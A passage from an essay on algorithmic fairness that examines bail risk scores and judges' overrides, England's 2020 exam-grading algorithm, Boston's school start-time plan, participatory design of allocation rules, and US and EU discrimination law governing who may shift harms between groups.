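In other fields, the harm can fall on different people. In a mortgage study that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe, a similar adjustment raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and of other approved applicants from 148,611 to 157,679. The rate of false approvals rose by 362%. If those borrowers can't repay, the lender loses money and some borrowers may lose their homes. But if the old approvals were biased, many of the "false" approvals are good loans the lender used to refuse. Telling these possibilities apart would require repayment records for the newly approved borrowers.

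### What judges do with the scores

All these calculations assume that somebody follows the algorithm, but judges often don't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but make the final decision. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look worse just for being lenient. On average, judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by deciding at random.

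The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm didn't know about. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Requiring all judges to follow the algorithm would prevent many mistakes but waste the best judges' knowledge.

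An algorithm's recommendation can change decisions independently of the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge may fear blame if someone they release commits a crime, and being able to point to official advice to release probably reduces that fear.

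Judges may also use the same kind of information differently for different defendants, which an audit of the software alone could not detect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, and some also saw a risk score. The score lowered the chance of a jail sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor ones. Judges who saw the score were therefore harsher on poor defendants, while those who didn't were harsher on affluent ones.

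Results outside experiments are just as mixed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where missed court dates and pretrial crime rose after the state made pretrial risk assessment compulsory. Detention fell more in rural areas than elsewhere, so how much defendants benefited depended partly on where they lived. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges used risk scores at sentencing but relied on them less over time. Judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, and the researchers detected no fall in crime.

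To find out whether a fairer algorithm makes bail fairer, a court would therefore have to test the judges and the software together. It could randomly vary whether judges see the old score, the new one or none, and record every release decision, missed hearing and violent conviction for each group. It would also need to count days in jail and lost jobs, because harm to a wrongly jailed defendant never appears in crime statistics. The trial could also randomly assign supervised release to some low-risk defendants whom judges would normally jail. This would show how some of these defendants behave when released, but it would create a small risk to the public that someone with the proper authority would have to accept.

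## Who has the authority to move the harm?

A public body can have the legal power to decide who bears a harm and still fail to get people to accept its decision. Protests stopped two such decisions, both made with algorithms. In 2020 England's exam regulator used one to keep each school's grades close to its past results, which is a kind of anchoring. In 2017 Boston's school district used one to share out early start times more evenly, which is a kind of reallocation.

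### Grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. They included A levels, which pupils in England take at about 18 and which universities use to choose students. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains what the algorithm did next. In outline:

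1. It calculated what share of the school's recent pupils had got each grade in the subject.
2. It adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
3. It gave out grades in the adjusted proportions, working down the teachers' ranking.

In Ofqual's worked example, 89 pupils at a school took a subject over three years. Six got the top grade, A*, and four failed. If an equally able class of 30 had taken the subject in 2020, the same proportions would have meant about two A* grades and one fail. The pupil ranked last by the teachers would have failed, even if the teachers had predicted a C for that pupil.

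The teachers' grades were generous, so Ofqual didn't simply accept them. In the summary of the same report, Ofqual calculates that the grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so a pupil's grade would have depended partly on how optimistic the school was.

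The algorithm treated small classes differently, because a few past pupils are a poor guide to the next few. Ofqual measured the size of a class by a kind of average that stays low if either number in it is low:

*n* = 1 ÷ (0.5 / pupils this year + 0.5 / pupils in past records)

If *n* was below 5, pupils kept their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the statistics, and in between it combined the two. For a school with 5 pupils this year and 15 in its past records, *n* was 7.5 and the teachers' grades had a weight of 75%. If the teachers gave 80% of the class a B or better and the statistics predicted 50%, the combined figure was 72.5%.

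Pupils in small classes therefore benefited from their teachers' generosity. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), about 8.3% of A-level entries from private schools were in classes this small, but only 0.6% of entries from sixth-form colleges, which are large state-funded colleges for older teenagers. Overall, the algorithm lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades (about 281,000), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About 65% of students had at least one grade lowered and none raised.

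The table shows the share of A-level entries that received an A or A*. The last column gives the grades students received after the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm.

| | 2019 exams | 2020 algorithm | 2020 final grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 21.4 | 26.7 | 28.9 |

The algorithm was supposed to preserve the old pattern of results, but it widened this gap by 5.3 points, mainly because of the exception for small classes. Giving students their teachers' grades widened it further. Ofqual could therefore truthfully say that the algorithm reduced private schools' advantage compared with unadjusted teachers' grades, and its critics that private schools had gained compared with the year before.

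### The same totals, different losers

Even where the algorithm reproduced the usual number of high grades, it didn't reproduce the way students usually miss them. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave MPs an example in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 would do worse than expected on the day and get a B. The algorithm had to select 200 students to get a B, though none of them had sat the exam.

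If the choice of which 200 students to mark down was unrelated to who would have had a bad day, about 160 of them would have got an A in the exam. About 160 other students would have received an A that they would have missed in the exam. There would still be exactly 800 As, but about 320 students would have a different grade from the one they would have earned. In tests on 2019 results, the algorithm came within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. That was about as consistent as ordinary marking, but one grade can decide a university place, and the tests assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly.

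The new errors also had a different cause. An exam can be unfair to a student who is ill or gets an unlucky question, whereas the algorithm could give a strong student too low a grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor said this problem affected about 0.2% of grades. If the same share applied to A-levels, that would be roughly 1,400 grades. Ofqual knew about the problem but couldn't tell in advance which grades were wrong, so it relied on appeals.

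Whether the algorithm lowered poorer students' results more than richer students' depends on the grade. The committee's chair cited government figures showing that, at grades C and above, it reduced poorer students' results by 10.42% and richer students' by 8.34%. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that at A and A* the reductions were larger for richer students. Ofqual concluded that the process was not biased against poorer groups, but it could still have made serious mistakes about individual students.

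### How the algorithm lost its authority

Ofqual had consulted the public for two weeks beforehand, and its *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) reports 12,623 responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 89% supported the aims of adjusting teachers' grades. 54% thought it fairest to emphasise schools' past results, while a third disagreed. One teacher feared that pupils would be "unfairly penalised due to poor performance of their predecessors". The respondents had chosen to take part, and only 943 identified themselves as students in year 11 or above, the years in which most pupils take these exams.

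Students got their A-level results on 13 August. Four days later, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that they would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. As a result, 97.8% of final A-level grades matched the teacher's, but later applicants would have to compete with people who had unusually high grades.

Taylor told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was believing the public would ever accept such a system. In his written statement, he doubted that a better algorithm would have made much difference, because students had no chance to influence their grades by showing what they could do. He also said that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall, then quickly change their minds when it affects them.

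Ofqual almost certainly had formal authority. Parliament had given it its powers, and the education secretary, who had decided to cancel exams, had ordered it to develop a replacement. But Ofqual could refuse an instruction that conflicted with its legal duties, one of which was to maintain public confidence. In the final days, it became unclear who was responsible. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, which it said it had agreed with the education department. The minister telephoned that evening to object, Ofqual's board met at about 10 o'clock, and the rules came down from its website. Someone who wanted to challenge the rules probably wouldn't have known which body to ask.

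### Boston's early starts

Boston staggers its school hours so that one bus can serve several schools. A 1990 policy divided schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and required them to swap times every five years. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, report that the district never enforced the swaps. By 2017 more than 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although research linked early starts to poor health and worse results among teenagers. Children in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start primary school later, and poorer high-school students were more likely to start before 7:30. Because the official policy was to rotate the bad times, Boston's actual pattern had less democratic authority than it seemed to.

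Bertsimas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed an algorithm that scored possible timetables for all 125 schools on goals such as later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, the needs of disabled pupils and lower bus costs. The district chose the weight of each goal. Under the plan the district selected, only 6% of high-school students would start before 8:00, and the share of primary-school children finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that the plan would free as much as $18 million for classrooms. The law professor Ellen Goodman later put the lost savings at up to $15 million in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019).

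The plan also did well when the district compared racial groups. White students had been the most likely to start between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour, but only 39% of them did. Under the new timetable, about 54% of students in each major racial group would start in that hour. On this measure, every group gained, so the plan satisfied the rule that no group should end up worse off.

It failed the same rule for many families. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that 84% of schools would change their hours. Some primary schools would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and parents with children at different schools could face three bus schedules. The district had held 17 community meetings and contacted about 10,000 people, but had not made clear how the change would affect each family. When it published the times in December 2017, more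 than 8,000 people signed a petition against them.

The MIT team noticed that most critics at a protest meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* suggests that families who gained followed the plan less closely, while those who lost marched on City Hall. Its author, Joichi Ito, had supported the protesters but later regretted the plan's defeat. But the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights also opposed the plan, because poorer parents often have less freedom to change their working hours. In Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students*, a local campaign group objected that children as young as four might start school at 7:15 and accused officials of using equity and savings "as excuses".

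Elected city councillors asked for a delay and got one. The Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* quotes a councillor thanking the superintendent for listening. The district kept the more efficient bus routes, which removed about 50 buses from the road, but did not adopt the new school hours, so families who had always had bad start times kept them.

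### What the rejections show about consent

We can't infer from these cases whether the public prefers anchoring to reallocation. English students objected to getting lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Boston parents objected to losing hours they had organised their lives around. Neither group had much reason to care whether the overall distribution stayed the same. As the earlier argument about expectations suggests, people seem to compare a new arrangement with what they personally had or expected, so they can reject an algorithm that preserves the old totals as readily as one that changes them.

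The cases also don't show that most people opposed either policy by the end. Neither place held a vote, and people who lose something are more likely to protest than people who gain. But the earlier consultations weren't consent either. Someone can support fair grades or healthier school hours without agreeing to be given a B or a 7:15 start, especially before knowing about either.

Unusual circumstances may also have mattered. English students had no exam to sit, and the autumn exams came too late to save many of their university places. Boston gave families only nine months' notice of changes of up to two hours. People might have accepted smaller changes or a longer transition. Delarue, one of the Boston designers, lists a December 2025 article in *Media Coverage* called "How San Francisco Schools Used Data Science to Let Kids Sleep In", so at least one other district seems to have had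 more success with such methods.

A better test of consent would show people several arrangements, ask which they would accept, and then show each person how their choice would affect them. Researchers could record how many changed their minds and whether those people would lose sleep, money or a university place. They would also need to contact people who rarely answer surveys. Bertsimas and colleagues found that schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to Boston's survey about start times, so simply counting the answers would have given those families too little influence.

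### Letting people build the rule

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, tried a more demanding form of consultation. It sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that serve people in need. Each delivery involves a choice between efficiency, which favours a nearby organisation, and equity, which may favour a more distant one in a poorer area. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to design an algorithm for these choices, and described the result in *WeBuildAI*.

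Participants compared pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in features such as distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. A model learned each person's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they chose whichever version, learned or written, represented them best. Whenever a donation arrived, each person's model ranked the possible recipients. The algorithm combined the rankings by Borda count, the voting method described in the section on chatbots, and gave staff a list of recommendations.

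Compared with the charity's past decisions, the algorithm sent more food to places with high poverty and poor access to food, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also thought the process was fairer, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. The study was small and based its comparison on past donations, so it doesn't show that fewer people went hungry. Participants also decided how many votes each group should get, and they gave the charity's own staff the largest share. The people who would eat the food were represented mainly by the organisations that served them.

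*Learning to be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) starts from the results people want instead of asking them to judge individual cases. Its main example is a programme that offers defendants free rides to court. If one racial group lives farther away, its rides cost more, so spending the same amount on each group means fewer rides in total and perhaps more people punished for missing a hearing. The paper proposes asking people how they would balance equal spending against these effects, then finding the policy that best fits their answers.

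Suppose a city has $5,000 for rides to court, and a ride costs $10 for people who live nearby and $50 for people who live far away. One ride in five prevents a missed hearing. If the city spends everything on people nearby, it can provide 500 rides and prevent 100 missed hearings. If it spends half on each group, it can provide 250 nearby rides and 50 distant ones, and prevent 60. Each $500 moved from the nearby group to the distant one narrows the spending gap by $1,000 but leads to 8 more missed hearings. Whether someone should prefer equal spending or the most efficient policy depends on whether they think that trade is worthwhile.

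This method's advantage is that it shows people the consequences of their principles. Many who support equal spending in general might change their minds on learning that 40 more people would miss court, while others might decide that a distant defendant shouldn't be left without help merely because the journey is expensive. However, the method doesn't determine whose answers should count or whether the city should average them when they conflict.

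### When a majority chooses who pays

A vote can also let a majority move harm onto a minority. In a town where most voters travel by car, they could replace Option D from the earlier car example with Option A, which harms fewer people in cars but more pedestrians, and slightly more people in total. The no-group-worse-off rule wouldn't prevent this, because neither design puts either group at more risk than average human drivers do.

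A fair procedure shouldn't depend on drivers' generosity, even though people don't always vote selfishly and many drivers have children who walk to school. The town could give pedestrians more votes, cap the harm to them at a lower level, or require a larger majority for any change that increased it. Each of these protections has drawbacks. If every group could veto changes that made it worse off, the families with the best school hours in Boston could keep them forever.

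Discrimination law gives some minorities protection that a local majority can't vote away. It also restricts how a developer can help them, in ways that vary by country.

### American law pulls in two directions

American discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, which means using an apparently neutral practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a disparate-impact case has up to three stages:

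1. The applicants show that a test or other practice excludes their group disproportionately.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. Even then, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less discriminatory effect.

So an employer has a reason to look for software that rejects fewer qualified people from a disadvantaged group. But in 1991 Congress prohibited employers from changing employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex, religion or national origin. A company that lowered the pass mark for Black applicants to equalise its error rates would probably break this rule, even if its test had underestimated them.

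*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that an employer can face a lawsuit whether it uses a test's results or discards them. The city of New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams and found that hardly any Black candidates would qualify for the available posts. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, it discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled five to four in their favour. It said the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable, not just a fear of being sued. But it also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

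If a developer compares several AI models before using any of them, no applicant has yet passed or failed. But if an employer runs the software, sees who would be hired and then changes the result because of their race, particular people can say that the change took a job from them. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that applicants have no automatic right to the results of whichever model the designer happened to build first. Designers have to choose data, goals and methods, and several equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same person.

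Pauline Kim argues that taking race into account while correcting faulty data or reconsidering what to predict need not count as discrimination. This seems to cover a hospital that stopped using cost as a measure of illness after noticing the harm to Black patients, since it would apply the new measure to everybody. Her argument helps less when a model replaces a person whose decisions are already known. A white applicant whom the old managers would have hired may feel entitled to the job, but that feeling hardly creates a legal right to benefit from the managers' bias.

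*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made explicit racial preferences riskier. The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, reasoning that when places are limited, favoring some applicants disadvantages others. The case concerned universities and didn't directly change Title VII, but lawyers will probably use its reasoning against hiring programs that lower one group's error rate by moving rejections to another.

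### The federal government changes sides

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aimed to remove disparate-impact liability wherever possible. It argued that the threat of this liability pushes employers to consider race and aim for racial balance. The order told federal agencies to make enforcement a low priority and to review existing cases and rules.

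The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Rejected job applicants can still bring their own cases, because an executive order can't repeal Title VII. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older applicants to pursue a nationwide age-discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applications. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil-rights rules for organisations it funds. This leaves a larger gap in enforcement than the one in employment, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private citizens can't sue to enforce those rules.

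Some states moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. A company that picks the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models could be following a state's advice while the federal government criticises the legal theory behind that advice.

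A second executive order, in December 2025, criticised state AI laws directly. It gave the example of a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force models to produce false results. That could happen if a developer changed accurate predictions merely to make two groups look equal, but not if the developer chose between equally accurate models or replaced a misleading label. The objection therefore applies to only some methods of redistributing errors.

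### European law and positive action

European Union law makes a similar distinction between *direct* and *indirect* discrimination. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an employer that hires only people taller than 180 cm. The rule applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. The employer can defend it only by showing that it is a proportionate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If another method would work as well with less harm to women, the defence should fail.

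Accurate statistics don't always justify treating groups differently. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ended an exception that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums. The statistics could be sound, since young men do have more car accidents than young women. But insurers could no longer use sex to set premiums in new contracts, so safer groups of women might pay more to cover the cost of men's accidents. In effect, the court moved a cost between groups because it considered equal treatment more important than precise pricing.

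EU law also permits *positive action*, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. The limits are fairly strict. In 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically promoted a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions based on an individual man's circumstances. An employer can't assume that an adjustment favouring a disadvantaged group is lawful just because its purpose is good.

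Software that ranks candidates for a company's board could recommend the one from the underrepresented sex when two are equally qualified. A 2022 EU directive requires large listed companies with too few women or men on their boards to apply this kind of preference, with exceptions for special reasons. An American company that voluntarily adopted the same setting would risk a claim of disparate treatment. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed a public employer to consider sex in a promotion, but the present federal government is hostile to such preferences.

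The EU's AI Act requires developers of *high-risk* systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them. These systems include many that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or mark students' work. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets developers use sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. But it doesn't specify which distribution of errors they should aim for, so developers still have to apply discrimination law and justify their choice.

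These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply to uses such as hiring and education from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime, but people may struggle to use it. Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues point out that someone who never sees a job advertisement may not know that software withheld it, let alone prove why.

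### What a legitimate decision would need

A body that wants to move harm from one group to another should have legal power over that harm and be answerable to the people who will bear it. A carmaker doesn't meet this condition merely because it can change its cars' software. A legislature or regulator might, but it should say in advance which official makes the final decision and who can overturn it. It should also publish each group's present risk and its expected risk under several alternatives, including making no change.

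People also need to see what the change would do to them while they can still influence it. Boston could have released draft school times a year earlier, with a tool that let parents enter their children's schools and compare timetables. The designers could then have rerun the algorithm with a limit on how far any school's hours could move, or with extra weight on keeping siblings' schedules compatible. The Regulatory Review notes that more stability would have meant less equity. But the school committee could have seen how much less, and asked poorer families whether they preferred a smaller improvement they could manage to a large one that disrupted their work.

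Officials would have to look for people who don't come to meetings. They could pay a random sample of residents to take part and recruit more people from small groups that face a high risk. These groups should also have some protection besides their votes. A decision could cap the risk to each group, as the no-group-worse-off rule does.

Individuals also need a way to correct mistakes before they cause harm. Ofqual had considered contacting strong students at historically weak schools on results day to tell them they had good grounds for appeal. It would have been better to review those cases before sending out the grades, even if this delayed some results. In driving or medicine, an appeal can't undo a serious injury, so the equivalent protection is a small trial that someone independent has the power to stop.

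The method must be lawful where the system will operate. Correcting a bad label or comparing models before deployment is usually legally safer than changing people's results afterwards according to their race or sex. A developer that sells the same product in several countries may need different versions, and should tell users when their version distributes errors differently from the others.

Finally, somebody has to check that the decision is carried out. Boston had a rule for sharing early school starts in 1990, and families could reasonably have expected their school's turn to end after five years. But the schools never swapped, and nearly three decades later most still had the hours they were given.
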